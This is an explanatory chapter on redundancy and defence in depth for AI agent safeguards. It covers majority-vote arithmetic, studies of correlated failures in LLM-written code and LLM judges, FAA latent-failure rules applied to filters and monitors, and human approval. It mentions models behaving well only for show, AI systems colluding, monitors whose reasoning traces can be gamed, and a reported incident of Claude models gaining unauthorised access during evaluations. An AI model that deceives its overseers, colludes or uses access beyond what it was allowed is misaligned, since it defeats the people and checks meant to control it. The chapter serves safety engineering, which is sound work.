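A reviewer that runs on the same base model as the agent shares the agent's blind spots, so the payment company might replace it with three reviewers, each built on a different model, and let the majority decide. Hardware engineers call this *triple modular redundancy*. When one of three computers fails, the other two outvote it and the system keeps working.

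### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose each reviewer misses a bad change with probability p, and the three fail independently. The majority passes the change if exactly two reviewers miss it or if all three do. There are three ways to choose the two that miss it, and each has probability p²(1 − p). Adding the case in which all three miss it gives

P(vote wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

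For p = 0.1 this is 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028, so the vote misses about one bad change in 36, while a single reviewer misses one in ten. Voting reduces errors proportionally more when the reviewers are better. At p = 0.01 the vote is wrong about three times in 10,000, compared with 100 times for a single reviewer. If p is above one half, voting increases the error rate because the majority is usually wrong.

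In practice the reviewers will rarely be equally good. If three reviewers miss 1%, 10% and 40% of bad changes, a majority vote misses about 4.4%. That is lower than the second reviewer's rate but more than four times the best reviewer's, because the two weaker reviewers can outvote the best one.

The formula also assumes that counting the votes never goes wrong. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, drop that assumption and allow for a shared cause of failure as well. If the voter itself fails with probability v, then

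P(system wrong) = v + (1 − v) × P(vote wrong)

If the voter fails with probability v = 0.01, the overall failure probability rises from 0.028 to about 0.038, and adding reviewers can't bring it below 0.01. The voter can fail even though it only counts three votes, because it is software that must handle cases such as a reviewer returning nothing.

For the shared cause they use the beta-factor method, which assumes that a fixed fraction β of failures strikes all the models at once. If the models are equally good, the shared cause has probability c = βp. When it is absent, each model still fails by itself with probability r = (p − c)/(1 − c), which keeps its total failure rate at p. The vote is wrong if the shared cause occurs, or if at least two models fail without it:

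P(vote wrong) = c + (1 − c)(3r² − 2r³)

If p = 0.1 and half of each model's failures are shared, then c = 0.05, r is about 0.053, and the result is about 0.058, which is about twice the figure for independent models.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Vote wrong, if each model fails 1 time in 10 | Vote wrong, if each model fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 0.000003 |
| 10% | 0.033 | 0.0001 |
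| 50% | 0.058 | 0.0005 |
| All | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The right-hand column shows that when models are reliable, sharing only a tenth of their failures makes the vote fail about 34 times as often as it would if they failed independently. The value of voting therefore depends mostly on how many failures the models share. Engineers first measured shared failures in programs written by people.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

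In the 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA proposed *N-version programming*. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, all the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. A second copy of a program contains every mistake in the first, but separate teams might make different mistakes.

The best-known test of that hope is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. (Leveson later developed STPA.) Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

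Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on 0.07% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the students had made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and did not think the specification was to blame.

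Hard cases alone can make programs fail together, even if no two programmers think alike. Suppose half the cases are hard, and each program fails on 19% of the hard cases and 1% of the easy ones, or 10% overall. If two programs fail independently within each group, both fail on (0.01² + 0.19²)/2, or 1.8%, of cases. This is nearly twice the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

Voting still reduced the failure rate. In Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the average rate falls from 0.0007 for one version to 0.00004 for three, an 18-fold improvement. The published counts imply that the rate would have been about one in a million if the versions had failed independently, so an engineer who multiplied their failure rates would have underestimated the actual rate by a factor of about 40.

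The reply was part of an angry dispute. Avizienis and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's programs came from a casual classroom exercise with too little testing. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a proper process as one with rules that keep the teams apart and requirements that encourage different designs. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA programs with published failure rates had failed far more often than theirs, and that they could find no sign that UCLA had tested whether failures were independent in its latest experiment. They also pointed to a NASA-led team that had built 20 versions by methods close to UCLA's. That team, which included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

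That seems to settle the narrow question. The wider question of whether N-version programming is worth its cost stayed open, and Knight and Leveson never claimed to have answered it.

### Why airliners use dissimilar computers anyway

Mark Joseph, one of the UCLA group, objected that versions that fail in different ways do not agree on a wrong answer, so the system produces no wrong output. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no output has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely.

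Two different programs, running on two processors, control the flaps and slats on the wings of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, and the crew can continue the flight and land without it. On railways around Gothenburg, in Sweden, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. These pairs do not depend on a majority being right, and they are dangerous only when both programs make a similar mistake at the same time.

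An aircraft's main flight controls cannot simply switch themselves off. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris write in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that the system must not send erroneous signals and must remain available. According to *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture*, the system has five computers, any of which can run the control software. The primary and secondary computers use different processors, with chipsets from different manufacturers, and different teams wrote their software in different languages. The secondary software is also simpler, providing only the critical functions. This simplicity may be worth as much as the other differences, for the same reason that run-time assurance uses a simple, verified backup.

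Dissimilar computers are a precaution against undiscovered design mistakes, but nobody can quantify their benefit. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability aviation requires, experiments cannot justify the assumption that two versions fail independently. Confirming that assumption would take the billions of hours of testing that using two versions was meant to avoid.

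### AI programmers repeat the experiment

N-version programming stayed rare because few companies could pay to develop the same software three times. AI has made extra versions cheap, so researchers are studying the approach again.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on a million random cases. Of these 48, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

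The failures again came from a mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program has to find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is far too large when the points lie almost in a line.

Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, which they call the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. These averages overstate the benefit of voting, though, because one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the other 47 average about 173. Voting removed the mistakes of individual programs but not the misunderstanding that some of them shared. As a result, 68% of the groups never failed, while nearly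 all the rest failed about equally often, on about 416 cases on average and never more than 419.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. They first discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. Of the rest, the average program had a 0.88 chance of passing every remaining test. A vote among three programs raised this to 0.90, and a vote among five raised it to 0.91. These gains were 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. Ordinary testing is most likely to miss these cases, and they are where a company would most want a second version to help.

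### Three models read chemical hazard statements

Tunctürk and colleagues tested voting on a working AI system rather than on programs. Their system looks up a chemical on the website of the European Chemicals Agency and returns its official hazard statements, for example that it is flammable. The last agent in the chain reads images of the web page. The researchers ran that agent on three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B) and kept every statement that at least two reported. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the agency's list exactly.

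Each model read saved pages for nine substances ten times, for a total of 270 calls. Server errors spoiled three of these calls. Two substances had only one hazard statement each and caused no failures, so all the differences come from the seven substances with several statements.

| | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
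| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, predicted from the three models | – | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The last column assumes that 80% of requests concern substances with several statements. Its ranges show how much the estimate changes under different starting assumptions, but they don't include the uncertainty from having so few substances.

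The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models. It protected the system well against Qwen's failures and did much better than Gemini, but it did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini, which never failed. GPT-5-mini is the fair comparison, because a company that used one model instead of a vote would use its best one. The vote's predicted failure rate is higher than GPT-5-mini's because, as explained earlier, two weaker models can outvote a strong one.

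The vote failed once, because of the voting procedure. A server error removed Gemini's answer, and the procedure continued with the two remaining models, which both had to agree. One of them left out a statement, so the vote dropped it. Tunctürk and colleagues had not included this fallback in their calculation. They had assumed that the voting procedure fails once in a thousand uses. If it failed on 5% of uses, the predicted failure rate would be 8.3% to 10.8%, which would remove most of the advantage over Gemini alone.

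Changing the share of common-cause failures made little difference. Even if the other two models shared all of GPT-5-mini's failures, the top of the predicted range would rise only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The method calculates shared failures as a fraction of the best model's total, and GPT-5-mini had very few failures. The share would have mattered much more with three equally good models, as in the earlier table.

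The sample is too small to support further conclusions. Ten readings of the same page are hardly ten separate tests, and every Gemini failure came from one substance. Counted by substance, GPT-5-mini had seven trials on the harder items and no failures, which leaves a failure rate as high as 35% plausible. The estimates for the vote and the best model then overlap. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, but this is weak evidence that their failures are independent. Gemini failed on one of the seven substances and Qwen on three, so their failures would fall on different substances by chance four times in seven.

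### Two copies of the same model

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured shared failures on a much larger scale. They ran 18,000 "missions", short retail and financial tasks such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. In each, one agent did its part and handed over to a second. Ordinary code rather than a model scored both agents. The first agent always ran on mistral-small-24b. They changed only the second agent's model, running 6,000 missions with each choice. They published their hypotheses before collecting the results.

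| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 39% | 37% | 90% | 784 |
| Another model from the same vendor (ministral-8b) | 39% | 51% | 74% | 131 |
| A model from another vendor (gemma-3-12b-it) | 38% | 37% | 79% | 107 |

With two copies of one model, at least one agent failed on 2,418 missions. Both failed on 2,177 of those, or 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if the agents had failed independently.

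The fourth column misleadingly makes a model from another vendor look worse than one from the same vendor, because ministral-8b is a weaker model and its frequent solo failures lower the share. The *odds ratio* avoids this problem. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded, so independent agents would score 1. By this measure, using a different model clearly reduced the dependence between agents. Changing the vendor as well made no reliable difference, although the researchers had predicted it would.

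The first agent's bad work may have caused the second agent's failure, so Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran smaller trials in which the agents never saw each other's output. Copies of one model still failed together far more than different models did. In one of these trials, two of the three agents always ran on the same model while the third agent's model changed. The dependence between those two agents' failures stayed the same, so the other differences probably came from the change of model.

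The exact figures will not carry over to other systems. The three models are fairly small, failed on more than a third of their tasks, and cannot represent all vendors. Some of the dependence must also come from missions that were hard for any model, and changing models would not remove that part.

### A guarantee without independence

Shared failures can help or harm, depending on how the agents are connected. They help when every agent in a chain has to succeed, because failures concentrated on the same missions leave more missions without any. The two copies of mistral-small-24b both succeeded on 60% of missions, compared with the 38% expected if their failures were independent. Shared failures do harm when one agent is meant to catch the other's mistakes, because both tend to fail on the same missions.

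Bhardwaj and colleagues show how to calculate a guaranteed success rate for the chain without assuming anything about how the agents' failures are related. Suppose three agents each succeed on 90% of tasks. If an engineer knows nothing more, the bound that Bensalem and colleagues use guarantees only that all three succeed together on at least 70%. Suppose tests also show that every pair succeeds together on 85% of tasks. The 90% of tasks on which the first agent succeeds then include the 85% of all tasks on which the second also succeeds and the 85% on which the third also succeeds. Those two sets must overlap on at least 85 + 85 − 90 = 80% of all tasks, so the guarantee rises to 80%.

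For larger groups, a computer does the same job by checking every possible pattern of successes and failures and finding the worst mixture that fits the measurements. Because the measurements come from a sample, the method replaces each one with a range and finds the worst case within those ranges. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried it on four copies of one model, which all succeeded on 53% of 717 missions. The method guaranteed at least 25% using only the results for single agents and pairs, and at least 41% when they added the results for groups of three.

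A more common approach is to fit a standard statistical model of dependence to the data. This can go badly wrong because different patterns of failure may produce exactly the same results for every pair. In a simulation built to expose this weakness, a lower limit that should have held 95% of the time held 36% of the time with 250 missions and 1% with 2,000. The limit held less often with more missions because the additional data reduced the margin of error around a wrong estimate.

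The payment company can use the same idea in reverse to set an upper limit on how often all its safeguards miss the same bad change, by counting how often any two of them do. If 3% of bad changes get past both the tests and the approver, then at most 3% get past all the safeguards, whatever the reviewer does. The limit holds only for changes like those in the sample and for the versions of the safeguards that the company tested.

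### Nine judges, about two votes

Evidence from other tasks points the same way. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models each judged about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independence predicts less than one. The study converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, φ = 0.391, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

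Adding more judges with the same correlation would hardly help. Twenty judges would be equivalent to about 2.4 independent votes, and no number of judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of many models can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, against 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so their mistakes added up instead of cancelling out.

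Even a perfect method of choosing among the models' answers fails when every model is wrong, which limits how accurate the combination can be. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured this limit for 67 models. On open-ended questions in mathematics, code and science, estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models underestimated the share of questions that every model gets wrong by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Nine models that seem only moderately alike when compared in pairs can therefore all fail on the same set of questions.

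The evidence conflicts on whether better models will share fewer mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study had more distinctive failures. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate. The two studies measure different things, since programs can fail the same test with different outputs. The payment company would be unwise to assume that shared mistakes will become less common as models improve.

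### Which differences help

Using different models is the best-supported kind of diversity. The results of Bhardwaj and colleagues support it, as do those of Nogueira and colleagues, who compared votes among three programs from a single model with votes that mixed models. The single-model votes achieved 27% of the gain that independence would have brought, and the mixed votes achieved 44%. However, diversity does not make up for weak members. The single-model groups were still slightly more reliable, at 0.92 against 0.90, probably because the strongest models supplied more of the programs that passed the basic tests.

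Other differences helped less. Mixing programming languages raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 37% to 44%. Mixing styles of prompt, including an instruction to be unconventional, raised it only from 41% to 44%. Ron and colleagues found that 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same cases. Changing the coding tool did not prevent identical failures either.

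A different company name is weak evidence of a different model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any connection. The payment company should therefore measure how often two models fail together instead of inferring it from the company names.

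None of these voting experiments tested a second check that works in a different way or uses different information, which is the kind of difference engineers would probably trust most. For example, a program that compares refunds with the bank's records would probably not share a language model's misreading of the refund policy.

The company also has to choose how to combine the verdicts. A reviewer's job is to stop bad changes, so the company could let any one reviewer veto a release. If three reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes independently, the veto rule lets through 0.1% of them, compared with 2.8% for a majority vote. But if each reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of good changes, the veto rule blocks 14% of good changes, while a majority vote blocks less than 1%. And if half of the reviewers' misses have a common cause, the veto rule lets through 5.0% of bad changes, only slightly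 fewer than the 5.8% for a majority vote.

The second reviewer's overall score is therefore a poor guide to its value. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10 of 100 bad changes that the agent actually made. One candidate for second reviewer misses 8, but the first reviewer missed all of those too. Another candidate misses 15, but the first reviewer missed only 3 of those. If either reviewer can block a release, 8 bad changes get through with the first candidate and 3 with the second, so the company should choose the second candidate despite its worse score.

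## Layers of safeguards and safeguards that fail unnoticed

Two reviewers that read the same code will usually miss some of the same problems, so the payment company can often gain more from adding a different kind of protection at another stage (defence in depth) than from adding a second reviewer (redundancy).

Suppose the company installs two filters that search outgoing emails for card numbers. If one crashes, the other still works. But if the agent puts the numbers in a compressed file that neither filter can open, both will let the email through, and so would a third filter of the same kind. Removing the agent's access to card numbers would prevent the leak whatever form the email took.

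### What each layer stops

Companies can place protections at every stage, from training a model to repairing damage. To compare them, suppose an employee asks an AI agent to email a thousand customers' card details to a contractor so the contractor can test a new payment screen. The employee means no harm and hasn't thought of using invented details.

| Layer | What it is meant to stop | How it could stop this leak | How it could miss it |
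|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Harmful knowledge and habits in the model itself | The model declines and offers invented details | The request is unlike anything in its training |
| Input filter | Harmful requests, before the model receives them | It blocks requests for card details | The employee asks for "the payments table" |
| Output filter | Harmful content on its way out | It blocks emails that contain card numbers | It cannot open a compressed file |
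| Permissions | Actions outside the agent's job | The agent has no key to the card records | An engineer has widened the key |
| Monitoring | Suspicious behaviour that no fixed rule forbids | An alert reports that the agent has opened a thousand records | Nobody reads the alert until the next day |
| Human approval | Mistakes in actions with serious consequences | An engineer has to agree to any email to an outsider | The engineer reads only the agent's summary |
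| Recovery | Further damage after everything else has failed | The company cancels the cards and issues new ones | Thieves use some cards first |

Training, filters and human approval work only if a model, a program or a person detects the danger. Permissions do not depend on detection, so they can also prevent harms nobody thought of. But they cannot protect against misuse of access that the agent needs for its work.

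The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 experts, covers most of these layers and finds limits in each. Content filters are very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Restricting what an agent can affect limits the harm it can do, but also rules out some useful tasks. The report therefore suggests that preventing certain harms may take defence in depth, such as combining a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. It discusses recovery separately, as part of societal resilience, where it also uses "defence in depth" to describe measures as varied as vaccine stockpiles and offline backups.

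According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), AI developers are also adopting defence in depth to limit the impact of individual safeguard failures, with protections during training, in deployment and in monitoring afterwards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse.

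A list of layers does not show how much protection they provide together. An aviation engineer would also ask whether they fail independently.

### Ten layers that may be worth one

Dung and Mai show with a short calculation how much depends on the answer. A single safety technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% chance of failure. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all fail together with probability

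0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

If the ten are perfectly correlated, so that all of them fail whenever one does, the probability is still 0.1. The ten layers then protect no better than one of them, and are ten times as likely to fail as the single better technique.

Real techniques will fall somewhere between these extremes, and a little dependence removes most of the benefit of adding layers. Suppose only 1% of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten at once. That cause has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is ten million times the probability that ten independent techniques all fail. Three techniques with the same shared cause would all fail with a probability of about 0.002, so adding the other seven only halves the risk. The developer would reduce the risk far more by removing the shared cause than by adding more layers.

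### Seven techniques and their shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai looked for shared causes among seven *alignment techniques*, which are methods for making a model behave as its developers intend:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
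- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- Debate trains models to argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed kind of model that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
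- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into easier ones for AI assistants. Developers train a new model on the combined result, then repeat the process.

They then judged whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. In this table, "yes" means that it might.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
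|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Early in training, the model starts to behave well only for show | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
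| Training on one narrow bad habit makes the model behave badly in general | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour in new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five weaknesses, and the columns for RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are identical. All three methods use feedback to adjust a model already trained on a large amount of text. If nobody can tell whether the model's refund code is correct, the feedback may be wrong whether it comes from a person, an AI rater or a weaker model. A supplier that used all three methods would therefore have much less than three layers of protection.

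Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in the table, but they are expensive, and Dung and Mai doubt that competing companies would pay for them. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. A model that behaves well only for show might learn to defeat representation engineering, but a debating opponent could expose it. Two debaters might collude against the judge, but this isn't a problem for representation engineering, which works on activity inside the model. Together, the two techniques leave only the last row of the table uncovered. But as far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has built debate into a leading general-purpose model, and the two techniques may not be compatible.

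### From shared weaknesses to joint failures

The table does not measure correlation. A "yes" means a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, which covers a wide range of probabilities. Suppose the condition arises 10% of the time and two techniques can fail only when it does. If both are then certain to fail, they fail together 10% of the time. If each then has an independent 20% chance of failing, they fail together only 0.4% of the time (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2). The table would have the same entries in both cases. A "no" does not establish independence either, because two techniques may share a cause of failure that the table leaves out, such as one team's mistake in the software for both.

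The entries are based on judgement, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. Some entries contradict their text. In the table, iterated amplification is resistant to deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. It would then have four weaknesses instead of two and would no longer be one of the strongest candidates. They also discuss the results as if representation engineering were safe from dangerous behaviour in new situations, although they count this as a key weakness in both the table and their detailed analysis.

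Cost also differs from the other conditions. A cheap technique can't make up for the expense of another, because a technique that nobody uses provides no protection. If the cost row is treated like the others, the best pair is Scientist AI with representation engineering, which covers every row. Debate with representation engineering has a similar problem if debate proves too expensive, since representation engineering would then be the only safeguard against a model that behaves well only for show.

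In general, developers still seem well advised to look for techniques that fail for different reasons, even if each is somewhat less reliable. But all seven techniques concern how developers build, train or adjust the model. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, testing and other outside controls, which they consider promising additions because they differ so much from these techniques. The payment company cannot control how its supplier trained the base model, but it can set permissions and refund checks that do not depend on that training.

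Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve, for example in case models begin to resist being shut down. This is sensible, but a reserve technique, like a standby pump, can fail unnoticed while it is not in use. It might stop working on newer models long before anyone needs it.

### The limit on hidden failures

A latent failure, one that nobody detects when it occurs, is dangerous because it removes a protection that everyone still relies on. The FAA calls such a failure *significant* if it would cause a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with one or more other failures or events. Manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, for example by adding a monitor that reports them. Where that is impractical, they must shorten the time a failure can stay hidden, for example with a self-test each time the system powers up.

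The FAA accepts that the time is short enough if

failure rate × longest time undetected ≤ 1/1000

The product on the left is approximately the probability that the part has failed by the end of that time. If a standby pump fails once in 100,000 hours on average, somebody has to check it at least every 100 hours. A manufacturer can instead show that the failure would never stay hidden for more than one flight. The FAA allows longer intervals when frequent checks would mean complicated work beside the runway, where mechanics might do more harm than good.

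The limit fits the requirement for catastrophes. Suppose losing both pumps would be catastrophic, and the main pump fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the standby has a probability of at most 1/1000 of having already failed, the aircraft loses both at a rate of at most

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

If the main pump fails ten times as often, the standby must be ten times less likely to have failed, so somebody has to check it every ten hours. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent.

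When two failures are enough for a catastrophe and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, three limits apply. The two together must occur no more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour, the probability of the hidden failure must not exceed 1/1000, and the other failure must not occur more often than about once in 100,000 hours. In the FAA's worked example, the hidden failure occurs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can last 1,000 hours, which gives a probability of 0.004. The other failure is so rare that the two together occur only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, which is below the first limit. The pair still breaks the rule because 0.004 is four times the limit for hidden failures. Checking for the hidden failure every 250 hours would reduce its probability to 0.001, which meets the limit.

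The separate limits make sense because an average over all aircraft hides which ones are at greater risk. Most aircraft have two working protections, but an aircraft with the hidden failure has only one. Until someone finds the problem, a single further failure on any flight would be catastrophic.

### Checking a filter that has gone quiet

AI safeguards can also stop working without any sign. A filter may time out under heavy load and pass text it has not examined. A monitor may lose its connection to the logs, or an engineer may switch off a check for a test and forget to turn it back on. A broken filter flags nothing, so it looks the same as a working filter that has received nothing it should flag.

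The isolation around a test can be missing in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models' cybersecurity safeguards had been intentionally turned off, which left more depending on the isolation, but a configuration mistake in another organisation's test environment let the models reach the internet. Before such a test, a simple program inside the environment could try to contact an outside address and cancel the test if it succeeds.

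The payment company can start from the FAA's arithmetic when deciding how often to check a safeguard. In general, the longest acceptable interval is a thousandth of the average time between silent failures. If the guard that stops oversized refunds silently fails once a year on average, the company has to check it about every nine hours. If it fails once a month, the company has to check it every 44 minutes, which only software can do. With monthly checks, a guard that fails once a year would have about an 8% chance of failing before the next check.

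Suppose that once in 100,000 changes, the agent and the other safeguards let through a change that would overpay refunds and permanently lose customers' money. If the guard has at most a 1/1000 probability of being out of action, and always works otherwise, this loss occurs at most once in 100 million changes, which is the 10⁻⁸ limit the company set earlier.

A useful check has to test more than whether the program is running. Every few hours, the company could send the guard a fake refund larger than its original charge, then confirm that the guard stops it and that an alert reaches the person on duty. On a test system, the company could also switch the guard off and confirm that refunds wait instead of going through.

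Even this check may miss some kinds of failure. Suppose the guard fails once a year on average and the company checks it every eight hours, but the invented refund is always in dollars. It reveals 90% of the ways the guard can fail, while the other 10%, such as a fault in handling yen, stay hidden until a thorough inspection every six months. The probability that the guard has a hidden fault can then reach about

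0.9 × (8 hours / 1 year) + 0.1 × (6 months / 1 year) ≈ 0.0008 + 0.05 ≈ 0.05

Nearly all the total comes from faults that the frequent check cannot find. Varying the currency and the kind of refund would help, but running the same check every hour would hardly make a difference.

This problem is worse for a filter that has to judge the meaning of text, because it can work well on familiar examples and miss unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a possible remedy. The company already paid hundreds of outsiders to look for ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. In October 2026, it reported that it had met its goal of building an automated system that finds at least as many weaknesses as all of them together, after comparing the two on its biological weapons filters. The system is mainly meant to find flaws in filters that are working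 as designed. A company could also run such a system after every update to check whether a filter has become weaker, which would be impractical for hundreds of people to do several times a week.

The FAA considers scheduled checks second best and prefers a monitor that reports a failure when it happens. The payment company can sometimes build one from the filter's records. If an input filter normally flags 2% of requests, the probability that it flags none of the next 500 is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000, provided the requests are unrelated. A simple program can raise an alarm after 500 requests in a row with no flags. This would catch a filter that has stopped working completely, but not one that now misses a single rare kind of request.

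### When a human response counts

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. The FAA lets manufacturers count on a pilot's response only if the alert appears, pilots recognise it, and they can act in time. The alert must cover every situation that calls for it, whatever the cause, and the response must not overload the pilots or require exceptional skill or strength. Even then, manufacturers may not use the pilots as a substitute for a sound design.

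The payment company's approver meets these conditions in some cases. Suppose a program detects that a change deletes the check for duplicate payments. It marks the deleted lines, explains the danger and holds the release. An engineer can understand this in a few minutes, and the release stays on hold if the engineer is away. In this respect the approver has an easier job than a pilot, because doing nothing is safe and the danger comes from approving a release by mistake.

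When a bad change has passed the reviewer and the tests, however, the approver sees no alert, only two favourable reports and a request for a signature. The FAA's first condition is therefore not met when the company needs the approver most. Finding the mistake without a warning is more like a mechanic's inspection than a pilot's response to an alert, so the company should count on it only if the approver has the time and information to inspect the change properly.

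Approvers often lack the time to inspect every change properly. At 10,000 changes a year, an approver receives about 40 each working day. Spending ten minutes on each would take almost seven hours, most of the working day. If the agent submits 200 changes in one morning, inspecting them all at that rate would take more than 33 hours.

People also tend to trust automated systems too much, which researchers call *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names this bias and the limited speed of human decisions as the main limits on human oversight, although it considers such oversight essential in some safety-critical uses. It adds that human bias and error can make the risk worse. A heise online news article about the findings, *AI Safety Report 2026*, says early evidence suggests that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking and encourages the bias. This evidence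 does not include an error rate for engineers who approve code, so the company would have to measure how often its own approvers make mistakes.

False alarms make the problem worse, and the FAA requires manufacturers to assess them along with missed alarms. Suppose 10 of the company's 10,000 changes a year are dangerous. A monitor catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless changes, or about 100. Only about one alert in 12 is then real. An approver may learn to dismiss every alert, because doing so is right about 11 times out of 12.

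The company could require approval only for changes that affect refund amounts, card details or permissions, and have the approver inspect the code before seeing the reviewer's verdict. It could also occasionally plant a bad change in the queue. An approver who has stopped reading can go unnoticed, just like a monitor that has stopped working, and a planted change reveals either failure.

### Monitors of reasoning and internal activity

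People cannot review everything an agent does, so companies use other programs and models to monitor it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search this text for signs of a harmful plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this method as effective but unreliable for finding flaws in a model's reasoning. If developers train a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, the text may stop reflecting what drives its actions.

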